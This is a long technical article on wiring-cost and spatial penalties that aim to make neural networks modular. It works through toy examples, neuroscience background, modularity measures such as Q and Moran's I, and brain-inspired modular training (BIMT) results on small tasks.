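# Wiring-cost and spatial penalties for making neural networks modular

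## Why the units of an ordinary network have no location

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Wiring-cost and spatial penalties are added to its training. They assign each unit a position in an imaginary sheet or box, then penalize long connections or reward similar responses in neighbouring units. Researchers mostly use them to try to make the network modular, so that separate groups of units do separate jobs. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers since the nineteenth century have explained the layout of brains by the resources that nerve fibres require.

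### Units, weights and penalties

In the standard design, the units form layers. An input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. An output layer holds the answer, and one or more hidden layers sit between them. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer.

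Training sets the weights. It relies on a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, then nudges all the weights accordingly and repeats this many times. Researchers often want something besides accuracy, so they add a penalty:

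total cost = loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much accuracy training will give up for a lower penalty. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, Σ|w|. Cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as cutting one from 5.02 to 5.01, so a connection that contributes little to accuracy shrinks to zero. With a penalty on squared weights, the reduction gets smaller as the weight does, so many small weights remain. Hanson and Pratt were already examining penalties of this general kind in 1988 as a way to reduce the number of connections and hidden units.

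### Swapping two units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, A and B, and one output, y:

A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
B = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂)
y = 4A − B

For the input (2, 1), A is 3, B is 5 and y is 7. Suppose a drawing of the network shows A on the left and B on the right. If we swap them and keep each unit's incoming and outgoing weights attached, the drawing and the order of the stored weights change, but y is still 7. The swap doesn't change the output for any other input either. This property is called permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the units of a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The swap also leaves the L1 penalty at 12 and the sum of squared weights at 32.

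A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, and two layers of ten have about thirteen trillion combined. All of them have the same loss and the same L1 penalty, so training doesn't favor any of them, and a unit's position in the layer is an accident of the random initialization.

*Growing Brains* (2023) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on twenty simple cognitive tasks. It then measured how closely units with similar roles were grouped, and compared each network with randomly shuffled copies of itself. Networks trained with the L1 penalty, or with no penalty at all, fell within the range of the shuffled copies. Only brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which penalizes connections by their length and periodically swaps neurons, produced an arrangement clearly outside that range.

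Once units have positions, swapping two of them can change the wiring cost, which is the sum over connections of length times absolute weight. Suppose that, in the small network above, x₁ and A are at the left end of a line of length 1, x₂ and B are at the right end, and the output is above the middle. If only horizontal distance counts, the wiring cost is 4.5. Swapping A and B raises it to 7.5, because the heavy connections from x₁ to A and from x₂ to B now cross the whole line. The network still computes the same function, but including this cost in training favors the first layout.

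Units without a location can still form groups. A network could contain two completely separate groups of units whose members are scattered all over the drawing. In practice, ordinary training tends to produce neither order nor groups. Bullinaria notes in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* that under standard gradient descent, processing in a hidden layer usually becomes fully distributed, and modules do not appear spontaneously.

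### Why anyone wants modules

The main attraction of modularity is practical. If everything a model can do in chemistry depended on one group of units with few connections to the rest, an engineer could study that group alone, correct it, or switch it off, and expect the model's other abilities to survive. Each of those operations is risky if the same units are also used for cooking and medicine.

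*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a distance-weighted penalty to make networks easier to inspect. The networks are trained by reinforcement learning to move towards a goal. In the obstacle tasks, they split into fully independent modules at high penalty strengths. The inputs for the x, y and z coordinates lined up with the outputs for movement along the same axes, so a reader could see the division of labour in a drawing of the weights. The separation was incomplete in a task where the agent had to reach a particular key. Both navigation modules kept using the key's identity however strong the penalty, because both needed it to navigate.

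Modules may also help a network learn. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, describe a problem they call interference, in which two tasks share a weight and one may require it to rise while the other requires it to fall. A weight used for only one task avoids this conflict. Researchers also hope that a modular network could learn new skills without losing old ones. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), simulated organisms that evolved with a penalty on network connections had more modular networks, learned associations faster in their first seasons and performed better over several years.

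Modularity does not reliably bring these learning benefits. In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria evolved network designs for fast learning and found that non-modular designs did better on many tasks, because the extra computing power of full connectivity outweighed the reduced interference from modules. Modules are therefore useful in a large model mainly for inspection and control, and training will probably have to encourage them deliberately.

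### What a connection costs a brain

A neuron sends its output down an axon, a fibre that takes up room in the skull, takes energy to build and run, and delays the signal in proportion to its length. According to *Modeling spatial, developmental, physiological, and topological constraints on human brain connectivity*, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed more than a century ago that nervous systems conserve space, material and time. The *Annual Research Review* on brain networks in development reports that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but consumes about 20% of its energy. The review also reports that most connections in any nervous system are short.

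Some early results suggested that evolution had found the best possible layout. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, the arrangement of the ganglia (clusters of nerve cells) needs less wire than any of 40 million alternatives. *Network architectures supporting learnability* cites this result as evidence for wiring economy. Only eleven ganglia are needed to produce that many alternatives, since eleven ganglia in a row have 39,916,800 possible orders.

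Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, looked again with finer data on 95 areas of the macaque monkey's cortex, with 2,402 projections between them, and 277 individual neurons of the worm, with 2,105 connections. Their program searched for layouts with less total wire by moving components to one another's places, three at a time, and leaving every connection attached to the same partners, as in the swap of A and B in the toy network. Rearrangement could save 32% of the wiring in the macaque and 48% in the worm. Some of the macaque swaps were anatomically implausible because cortical areas differ greatly in size, but the saving was still 12.5% when the program could only exchange areas within 5% of each other's size.

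The excess wire comes from long connections. More than a tenth of the macaque projections span over 40 millimetres, in a network whose most distant components lie 69 millimetres apart. To find out what these projections contribute, Kaiser and Hilgetag built comparison networks with the same positions and number of connections, but used only the shortest possible connections. These networks needed up to 90% less wire, but signals took significantly more steps to get from one component to another. Fewer steps mean less delay, less noise and less risk of the signal being lost, which is a real risk because a single synapse fails to transmit between 50% and 90% of the time.

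Kaiser and Hilgetag also report that path lengths in real nervous systems are close to the theoretical minimum. This is weaker evidence of fine tuning than it seems, because their randomly connected networks also came within about 2% of the minimum, on a scale from the shortest paths to the longest. Short paths are easy to get with unlimited wire, but harder to get when wire is limited. In a mathematical model of the limited case, *Spatial small-world networks*, Petermann and De Los Rios added shortcuts to a regular lattice using a fixed amount of wire. Many short links and a few long ones gave shorter average paths than links of evenly spread length. A penalty that removed every long connection from an artificial network would thus go further than brains do, and would make distant units communicate through many intermediaries.

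A preference for short connections also partly explains the modules in brains. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* (2016) compared the known modules of mouse and fly brains with those of artificial lattices that gave the strongest weights to the shortest pathways. On an overlap score where 1 is a perfect match, the lattices scored 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly, while benchmark models scored 0.84 for both. In *An architectonic type principle integrates macroscopic cortico-cortical connections with intrinsic cortical circuits*, Hilgetag, Beul and colleagues (2019) found that in the macaque, similarity in neuron density was a more consistent predictor than proximity of whether two areas were connected.

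### The first experiments with artificial networks

*Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (Jacobs and Jordan, 1992) introduced the idea to machine learning. Jacobs and Jordan asked whether the specialized regions of an adult brain could develop from a simple preference for short-range connections, so they trained networks whose units had positions and whose learning favoured short links. One test was the "what and where" task. In its usual form, a network sees one of nine patterns in one of nine places on a grid of five by five pixels and must report both the pattern and the place. Jacobs and Jordan found that the bias led networks to divide tasks into subtasks and decoupled the parts of recurrent networks. Units came to receive input from and send output to small neighbourhoods, and the networks developed features of the brain's topographic maps, in which neighbouring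 cells respond to similar things.

Di Ferdinando and colleagues objected that Jacobs and Jordan had positioned the units by hand in a way that made separate "what" and "where" modules likely, and so had partly built the result into the set-up. Later work somewhat supports the objection. When Bullinaria and a colleague simulated growing neurons, modularity appeared only after they limited the length of connections and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart.

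Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, mention a different doubt, that the result of Jacobs and Jordan had failed to replicate with other learning algorithms. They cite Bullinaria (2001), *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, which does not really bear on the point because its experiments include no cost for length. It shows that modular designs evolve under one measure of error and non-modular ones under another.

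Clune and colleagues used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. Their networks had at most 23 units and received input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns in each half counted as objects, and the task was to detect whether both halves contained one. A population of 1,000 networks reproduced with random mutations for 25,000 generations, and the experiment ran 50 times under each of two conditions. In the first, selection depended only on accuracy. In the second, it also favored a low connection cost, but only a quarter of the time. This cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, regardless of their weights.

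The connection cost raised median modularity Q, which measures how much more often connections fall within groups than chance would predict, from 0.18 to 0.42. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The median network was 100% correct with the cost and 98% correct without it. A separate search found perfect networks at many levels of modularity, which explains why selection for accuracy alone did not tend to find the modular ones. Modular networks also adapted faster. When the question changed from "both sides?" to "either side?", networks with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to master it, while the others needed 65.

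This design largely addresses the complaint about hand-placed units. Only the inputs and outputs had fixed places, and the program moved the hidden units to wherever they needed the least wire before measuring the cost. When Clune and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that left and right pixels were no longer neighbours, Q was still 0.35, not significantly different from the main result. But modularity also rose in much the same way when they replaced length with a count of connections, so it is unclear how much distance itself contributed. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection cost also produced modules nested within modules on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

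Even with the connection cost, 44% of the runs on the retina task did not put the left and right inputs into different modules. Clune and colleagues also changed the task to detecting whether any four of the eight pixels were lit, which requires information from the whole retina and has no obvious subtasks. The connection cost still raised Q, though by less. A connection cost can evidently divide a network into groups even when the task has no separate jobs for them.

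## Three meanings of "module" and how each is measured

Researchers use the word "module" in at least three ways. A graph module is a group of units more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the network, and finding one requires only the weights. A spatial cluster is a group of neighbouring units with similar responses or roles, so finding one also requires the units' positions and a record of what each unit responds to. A functional module is a group of units whose removal harms one ability and largely spares the others, so finding one requires removing units and testing the network again.

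A network can have any one of these without the other two. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four hidden units in two identical pairs:

A₁ = A₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
B₁ = B₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Suppose there are two tasks, and the answers to them are:

y₁ = A₁ + A₂ + B₁ − B₂
y₂ = A₁ − A₂ + B₁ + B₂

For the input (3, 1), each A unit has the value 4 and each B unit has the value 2, so y₁ is 8 and y₂ is 4. If we remove both A units, y₁ drops to 0 but y₂ stays at 4, because the A units' contributions to y₂ cancelled out. If we remove both B units, y₁ stays at 8 and y₂ drops to 0. The A pair and the B pair are therefore functional modules. They are not graph modules, because every hidden unit has equally strong connections to both inputs and both outputs. They are also not spatial clusters if the units sit on a line in the order A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂, because no unit is next to the other unit in its pair.

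Changing the order to A₁, A₂, B₁, B₂ creates spatial clusters. We can then get rid of the functional modules by changing only the signs of some output weights:

y₁ = A₁ + A₂ + B₁ + B₂
y₂ = A₁ + A₂ − B₁ − B₂

The same input now gives 12 and 4. Removing the A pair changes both answers by 8, and removing the B pair changes both by 4, so neither pair serves only one task.

We can get graph modules alone by building two copies of this last network and averaging their answers. No connection joins the copies, so each is a graph module. Removing either copy halves the answers to both tasks, so neither copy specializes in a task. If the A and B units alternate along the line, there are no spatial clusters either.

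### Graph modules and modularity Q

The usual measure of graph modules is modularity Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. For a given division of a network into groups,

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups. L is the number of connections in the whole network and l is the number inside the group. Each connection has two ends, and d counts the ends attached to the group's units. The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the group. The second is roughly the share that would fall inside it if we cut every connection in half and rejoined the ends at random. In a neural network, sums of absolute weights replace the counts.

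The Q of a network usually means the highest Q of any division. Checking every division is feasible only for tiny networks, so researchers use programs that search for one with a high Q. With k groups, Q can't exceed 1 − 1/k. The two separate copies in the example above reach the limit for two groups, 0.5. The single network with four hidden units has a Q of 0, as does any network of two sets in which every member of one set connects equally to every member of the other (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025, *Modularity and random graphs*).

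Now take 100 units in a ring, each joined only to its two neighbours, and cut the ring into 10 equal arcs. There are 100 connections. Each arc has 9 connections inside it and 20 connection ends, so

Q = 10 × [9/100 − (20/200)²] = 1 − 10/100 − 1/10 = 0.8

That is a very high score for a network with no communities. Every unit has the same surroundings, so we could move all ten cuts one step round the ring and get the same Q from different groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral worked out the general case in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. A ring of S units cut into r arcs scores 1 − r/S − 1/r. The score is highest when r is √S, which gives 1 − 2/√S. Ten arcs is therefore the best cut for 100 units, and a ring of 10,000 units would score 0.98 with its best cut.

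The ring scores well because its connections are all short, so any compact stretch of it keeps most of its connections inside. The same happens when short connections link nodes on a sheet or in a box. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues, 2016) compared six artificial networks with equal numbers of connections. Three had two, four and eight real modules, respectively. The others were a random network, a lattice and a "geometric" network in which the chance of a connection depended only on distance. The eight-module network had the highest Q, but the lattice and the geometric network came next, ahead of the networks with two and four modules.

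A length penalty can therefore raise Q through geometry alone. It makes a network more like the ring or the lattice, which raises Q whether or not the network's parts perform different functions. This applies to Clune and colleagues' task with no obvious subtasks and to the Q values reported for spatially embedded recurrent networks (seRNNs).

Removing connections has a similar effect. In large random networks with an average of c connections per unit, McDiarmid and Skerman put Q between 0.668/√c and 3.06/√c, so sparser networks tend to score higher. That may be why Clune and colleagues saw much the same rise in Q when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length. In an example from Guimerà and colleagues, a random network has 200 units and about 400 connections. A good search finds seven groups with about 36 connections inside each, compared with about 8 in a random division.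 The formula gives the division found by the search a Q of nearly 0.5.

*Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) warns against the common habit of treating any Q above 0.25 or 0.3 as a sign of modules, and recommends a statistical test instead. McDiarmid and Skerman show that a random division of any network has an average Q below 0, so a division found by a search program will almost always have a higher Q, whether or not the network has modules. A fair test compares the network's Q with the Q that the same search finds on random networks.

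### Allowing for distance

Random networks are still too easy a comparison if they ignore space. In the test by Betzel and colleagues, the lattice and the geometric network both scored higher than the random network, although none of the three had any real modules. The remedy is to change what counts as chance. Q is also a sum over all pairs of units in the same group, in which each pair adds its actual connection weight minus its expected weight. The rule that supplies the expected weights is the null model. In the standard null model, the expected weight depends only on how many connections each unit has. Expert, Evans and colleagues (2010), in *Uncovering space-independent communities in spatial networks*, made it depend on distance as well:

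expected weight between i and j = Nᵢ × Nⱼ × f(distance between i and j)

N is the size or importance of a unit, which can be measured by its number of connections. The function f is calculated from the network itself. For each distance, it equals the total connection weight between all pairs of units that far apart, divided by the sum of Nᵢ × Nⱼ over the same pairs.

In the ring, distance predicts connections perfectly, because two units are connected if and only if they are adjacent. The expected weight therefore equals the actual weight for every pair, and Q falls from 0.8 to 0 no matter how the units are divided.

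Expert and colleagues tried the method on six months of mobile phone calls between 571 Belgian communes. Standard Q produced 18 compact regions. With the distance-aware null model, the two largest groups covered about 75% of the communes and closely followed the border between Dutch and French speakers. The method grouped Brussels, a mostly French-speaking city inside Flanders, with the French speakers. Expert and colleagues also generated random call volumes that depended only on distance and the number of customers. These scored 0.71 on standard Q, against 0.80 for the real calls, so most of the standard score came from geography. On the distance-aware version, the random calls scored 0.005 and the real ones 0.088, a proportionally much larger gap.

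The same test could be used to check whether a network trained with a wiring penalty is more strongly grouped than short wiring alone would make it. A researcher would measure f from the trained weights, search for the best division under the distance-aware null model, and repeat the search on random networks with the same f. If the trained network scored no higher than the random ones, its tendency toward short connections would be enough to explain its groups.

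The test is strict, perhaps too strict for this purpose. People who use wiring penalties want modules to be compact, and if they are, most short connections lie inside a module. The function f then accounts for part of the structure the test is meant to detect. The structure left to detect consists mainly of missing connections between neighbours on opposite sides of a module border and unexpectedly strong connections between distant members of the same module.

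The result also depends on the form of the null model. Betzel and colleagues assumed that the chance of a connection in the human brain falls exponentially with distance, and many of the modules they found spanned both hemispheres. They checked these modules against shuffled module assignments, so McDiarmid and Skerman's objection to random divisions applies. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) compared several spatial null models and concluded that the choice should reflect how the connections arose. For instance, a null model for a layered neural network should not include connections within a layer if the design rules them out.

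In *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014) compared a map of human cortex with rewired versions of it instead of using a formula. The map has 998 regions and 17,865 connections. To rewire it, they repeatedly picked two connections and swapped an endpoint between them, keeping the swap only if no region's total connection length rose above its original value. The real cortex was significantly more modular than the rewired versions, so short wiring does not explain all of its modularity. The same procedure would work on a trained artificial network.

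### Small-worldness

Studies of brain-like networks often report small-worldness alongside Q. A small-world network combines dense local connections with short paths between distant units. The clustering coefficient, C, measures the first property. It is the proportion of a unit's neighbours in the network that also have a connection to each other, averaged over all units. The average path length, ℓ, is the number of steps on the shortest route between two units, averaged over all pairs. A common index compares both with a random network of the same size:

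small-worldness = (C / C of random network) ÷ (ℓ / ℓ of random network)

Samu and colleagues use a version of the small-world index based on the inverse of path length, which works better for networks with disconnected parts. A small-world network has much higher clustering than a random one and similar path lengths, so its index is well above 1 in either version.

A network can have an index above 1 without being a small world. Suppose each unit in the ring of 100 is also joined to its second neighbours. C is then 0.5, compared with about 0.04 in a random network, and ℓ is about 13 steps, compared with a little over 3. The index is about 3, but the paths are far too long for a small world. Adding a few random shortcuts would shorten them and make the ring a small-world network, but it still wouldn't have any communities. Small-worldness is therefore not evidence of graph modules, let alone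 functional ones.

### Spatial clusters

Measuring a spatial cluster starts with a number for each unit, such as how strongly it responds to faces. Moran's I, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, is a measure of whether neighbours have similar numbers:

I = (average of (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) over neighbouring pairs) ÷ (average of (xᵢ − x̄)² over all units)

Here xᵢ is the response of unit i and x̄ is the mean response. The product is positive when two neighbours' responses are on the same side of the mean, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

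Six units in a row with responses 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 have a mean response of 0.5. The product of the two units' deviations from the mean is 0.25 for four of the five neighbouring pairs and −0.25 for the middle pair, so the average is 0.15. Dividing by the variance, 0.25, gives I = 0.6. If the responses alternate, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, then I is −1. Random placement of n units gives an average I of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 here and close to 0 on a large sheet.

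A shuffling test shows whether a value of I could easily be due to chance. It randomly reassigns the responses to the positions many times and recalculates I each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an I at least as high as that of the real arrangement. Three 1s and three 0s have only 20 possible arrangements, and two of them are perfectly divided, so even a perfect division has a p-value of 0.1. With ten of each, there are 184,756 arrangements, so a perfect division would be very strong evidence against chance.

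Yarrow, Razak and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting and Quantifying Topography in Neural Maps*, applied shuffling tests to seven other measures of spatial order. They used simulated maps with noisy responses and few sampled neurons, because real recordings often have both problems. Six measures worked well, but the seventh, the length of wire needed to join cells with neighbouring preferences, often failed to detect order that was present. The tests also found that preferences for sound direction were significantly ordered in the auditory cortex of all eight bats examined, with 14 to 36 cells recorded per bat.

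Moran's I can be just as high when the units don't form separate clusters. If the six units respond 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, it is again exactly 0.6, although the responses change smoothly and there is no border. A researcher who wants to show separate clusters also has to look for borders. If training included a smoothness loss, which is low when nearby units are similar, a significant result shows mainly that the training worked.

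### Functional modules

Researchers often look for functional modules by measuring selectivity. A unit is selective for faces if it responds more strongly to faces than to other images. But selectivity doesn't show that the network needs the unit to recognize faces. The unit's outgoing weights may be close to zero, or its effects may cancel out, as those of the A units did in y₂. Other units may also carry the same information, so that removing this one loses nothing. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, borrow Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson's comparison that a car's speedometer tracks its speed, but watching it explains little about what moves the car.

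Even whole groups of selective units may be unable to work alone. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained image classifiers in which groups of units competed for each image. They rewarded having a clear winner for each image and spreading the images evenly across groups. When only the winning group was active during training, the groups specialized in certain classes of image and each could work alone. When all groups stayed active, they also became selective but relied on one another.

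The more direct method is ablation, or switching off chosen units or weights to see which abilities get worse. Removing almost any large group will do some damage, so the damage has to be compared with the effect of removing random groups of the same size. A lack of damage is also hard to interpret, because if two groups can each do a job, removing either one alone has no effect and the job seems to depend on neither.

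If removing group A harms task 1 and spares task 2, A may be a module for task 1, or task 1 may just be harder and suffer first from any damage. To address this problem, a double dissociation requires that removing A harms only task 1 and that removing another group, B, harms only task 2. The method comes from the study of brain injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example of Broca's area, where damage impairs producing speech, and Wernicke's area, where damage impairs understanding it.

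A double dissociation is good evidence of functional modules, but it can mislead if researchers search for one. In one simulated reading network with no separate parts for abstract and concrete words, damage to one pathway mainly impaired reading of abstract words, and damage to another mainly impaired reading of concrete words. Yet random damage to either pathway could produce either impairment. Researchers who tried enough lesions would eventually find a matching pair, so it is safer to choose the groups before the test and repeat the test on many trained networks.

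High modularity in the graph does not guarantee a double dissociation either. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two halves of 100 units each. Each half saw one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so the halves needed to share only one bit. Béna and Goodman fixed the fraction p of possible connections between the halves, which gives a modularity of Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), with a maximum of 0.5. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of those connections exist, they found little or no specialization. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than about 1% exist.

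The 2025 study used smaller halves and added an ablation measure, and specialization was still weak when Q was above 0.4. It was stronger when units or connections were scarce, and weaker when the two digits tended to match. These are toy networks, and the exact thresholds will differ in other networks. But giving each half its own input favoured specialization, so groups that share an input, as in most larger models, may need to be even more separate before they specialize.

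## Penalizing connection length and swapping neurons: brain-inspired modular training

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) trains a network by ordinary gradient descent with an added connection cost, like the one Clune and colleagues used in simulated evolution. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced it in *Seeing is Believing* to make networks easier to interpret. They wanted to see a network's modules in a drawing of its weights, without deciding beforehand how many there should be or what each should do.

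### Positions and the length penalty

In the basic version, each layer is a horizontal row of evenly spaced units. The row has width A, and the gap between neighbouring rows is g. The length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two units plus the gap:

d = |x − x′| + g

In the preprint, this formula multiplies the horizontal distance by A, although the positions already include A. The journal version, *Seeing Is Believing* (2023), corrects this.

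The penalty is the wiring cost plus a smaller charge for biases, which are adjustable constants that units add to their sums:

total cost = loss + λ × (Σ d|w| + Σ g|b|)

Every length includes the same gap, so the wiring cost has two parts:

Σ d|w| = g × Σ|w| + Σ |x − x′| × |w|

The first part is an ordinary L1 penalty, and the second depends on horizontal distance. If A is 0, all the units in a layer are in the same place and only the L1 penalty is left. A larger A penalizes long connections more heavily. Liu and colleagues mostly used A = 2. With a gap of 0.1, a connection across the full width is then penalized about 21 times as much per unit of weight as a vertical one. With a gap of 0.5, which they used for the larger tasks, it is penalized about 5 times as much.

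During training, the penalty pushes each weight towards zero with strength λ × d. A connection stays nonzero only if weakening it would raise the loss at least that fast. When λ is 0.01 and the gap is 0.1, the threshold is 0.001 for a vertical connection and 0.021 for one that spans the layer. So if two connections are equally useful, the longer one is more likely to disappear.

Liu and colleagues changed λ during training. For the tasks with mathematical formulas, it was 0.001 for 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 for the last 5,000. For addition and permutations, the values were 0.1, 1 and 0.1 over the same periods. For the transformer and the image classifier, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and finally 0.3, with 10,000 steps at each value. A weak penalty at the start presumably lets the network find a solution before it loses many connections. Weakening the penalty again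 at the end would let the surviving weights regain some of their lost size.

### Swapping units

Every 200 steps, the program looks for swaps that would lower the wiring cost. It first scores each unit by its total weight:

score = Σ|incoming weights| + Σ|outgoing weights|

It then takes the k units with the highest scores in each layer. For each one, it calculates how trading places with each other unit in the layer would change the wiring cost, and it makes the swap that lowers the cost most, if any would lower it. Liu and colleagues set k to 6 for the formulas and 30 for most other tasks. In a layer of 100 units, setting k to 30 requires checking at most 2,970 swaps, whereas the layer has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings.

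Input and output units can also move, except for image pixels. This reduces the risk of building the modules in by hand, a problem that Di Ferdinando and colleagues saw in the work of Jacobs and Jordan.

For an example of a swap, put two inputs, x₁ and x₂, at horizontal positions 0 and 1. Hidden units H and K are also at 0 and 1, the output y is midway at 0.5, and the gap between layers is 0.1. The incoming connections cross:

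H = max(0, x₂)
K = max(0, x₁)
y = H − K

The two crossed connections each have a weight of 1 and a length of 1.1, so together they add 2.2 to the penalty. The two outgoing connections each have a length of 0.6 and together add 1.2. Swapping H and K, along with their weights, makes the incoming connections vertical and cuts their penalty to 0.2. The outgoing connections still add 1.2 because the output is equally far from both positions. The network computes the same function as before.

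Gradient descent would have to change the weights gradually to reach the new layout, and the networks along the way would give wrong answers. Halfway along the direct route, both hidden units receive 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and both outgoing weights are 0, so the output is always 0. If the inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1 and the loss is the mean squared error, the loss at that point is 0.21. With λ at 0.01, the total cost is 0.034 at the start, 0.22 halfway and 0.014 at the end. Because gradient descent makes small changes that lower the total cost, it would shrink the crossed connections slightly, then stop when shrinking them further would raise the error more than it reduced the wiring penalty.

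A less direct route doesn't solve the problem. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) builds paths between a network and its swapped copy by making two units more alike until they are identical. At that point the network can compute only what a network with one fewer unit could. A path like this that starts at a minimum of the loss has to climb to a saddle point before it can descend. In the example, a single hidden unit can't compute H − K, so the error has to rise. A larger network might have a better-placed spare unit that could replace H. But the spare unit's new connections would add to the wiring cost before they were useful, so the penalty would discourage them from forming.

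Swapping can get stuck too, because the program evaluates swaps in one layer at a time. Suppose an input and an output are fixed at the left end of the drawing, and the two hidden units that connect them, in successive layers, are at the right end. Moving only one hidden unit to the left shortens one connection and lengthens another by the same amount, so the program leaves both where they are, even though moving both would shorten the chain. The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* lists this among the method's limitations.

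Swapping alone also can't create modules. *KAN 2.0* (2024) tested it on trained networks. One ordinary network had five outputs, each depending on a different pair of input bits, and swapping made its modules visible. Another computed the majority of three majorities, each taken over three bits. That task also divides neatly into parts, but the network's overall structure was unclear before and after swapping.

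### Results on eight small tasks

Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on eight tasks. The results below come from the journal version and are averaged over five runs. Q denotes modularity.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | BIMT | Q, ordinary | Q, BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | loss | 0.0052 | 0.0074 | 0.207 | 0.581 |
| Formulas with shared parts | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000080 | 0.151 | 0.543 |
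| Nested formula | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 | 0.145 | 0.392 |
| Two moons | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0.291 | 0.338 |
| Addition modulo 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0.194 | 0.535 |
| Permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0.129 | 0.634 |
| In-context regression | loss | 0.000078 | 0.00018 | 0.085 | 0.161 |
| Handwritten digits | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.2% | 0.073 | 0.238 |

BIMT raised Q on all eight tasks, but short and sparse connections tend to raise Q by themselves, and an L1 penalty alone produced most of the increase on four of the tasks. Accuracy fell only slightly on the classification tasks. On the nested formula, the loss was about eleven times as high as with ordinary training, but still low in absolute terms.

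The formula tasks make it easy to check whether the drawing matches the structure of the problem. In the first, the network had to compute two outputs from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)
y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

BIMT split the network into two parallel parts, one for each output. This is the clearest case of functional modules in the work of Liu and colleagues, since removing one part can't affect the other's output if no connection joins them. It is also the easiest case, because the two outputs share no inputs.

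In the second task, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². After training, one hidden layer had only three active units, one for each square. The unit for x₁² contributes to all three outputs, so the network's parts correspond to steps in the calculation rather than to separate outputs. The third task was to compute the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)². Here one layer had a single active unit, which closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

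These networks were small enough for Liu and colleagues to write down what some parts computed. In the first task, for instance, the network approximated x² as

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The formula gives about 0.98 when x is 1 and 0.83 when x is −1, but the correct answer is 1 in both cases. A reader can see from the formula what the circuit does and how rough it is.

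The two-moons task is to tell apart points from two interlocking crescents. The trained network used only six hidden units, and Liu and colleagues could write the whole classifier as one formula. They also removed the remaining weights one at a time and found that each removal could cause errors.

### Three modules for one sum

Addition modulo 59 wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Liu and colleagues represented each number from 0 to 58 with an embedding, a list of 32 adjustable values. The network received the embeddings of two numbers, passed them through two hidden layers and chose one of 59 answers. It trained on 80% of the possible pairs.

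The finished network looked like a tree with three separate roots, modules A, B and C, each drawing on its own part of the embeddings. The embeddings placed the 59 numbers around a circle in A and B, and formed a three-dimensional bow tie in C. Liu and colleagues switched off one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. Random guessing would score 1.7%.

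A circle can represent addition because adding two numbers corresponds to adding two angles. A circle with frequency f puts the number t at f × t/59 of a full turn. According to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the main signal that a unit with this frequency adds to the score of a candidate answer c is proportional to

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/59)

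This is 1 for the correct answer and 0.994 for the two candidates next to it on the circle, so one frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbors. Other frequencies put different candidates next to the correct answer. With frequencies 1 and 8 together, the correct answer leads the runner-up by 0.32. Adding frequency 27 raises the lead to 1.03, and removing any one of the three cuts it to between about 0.1 and 0.3.

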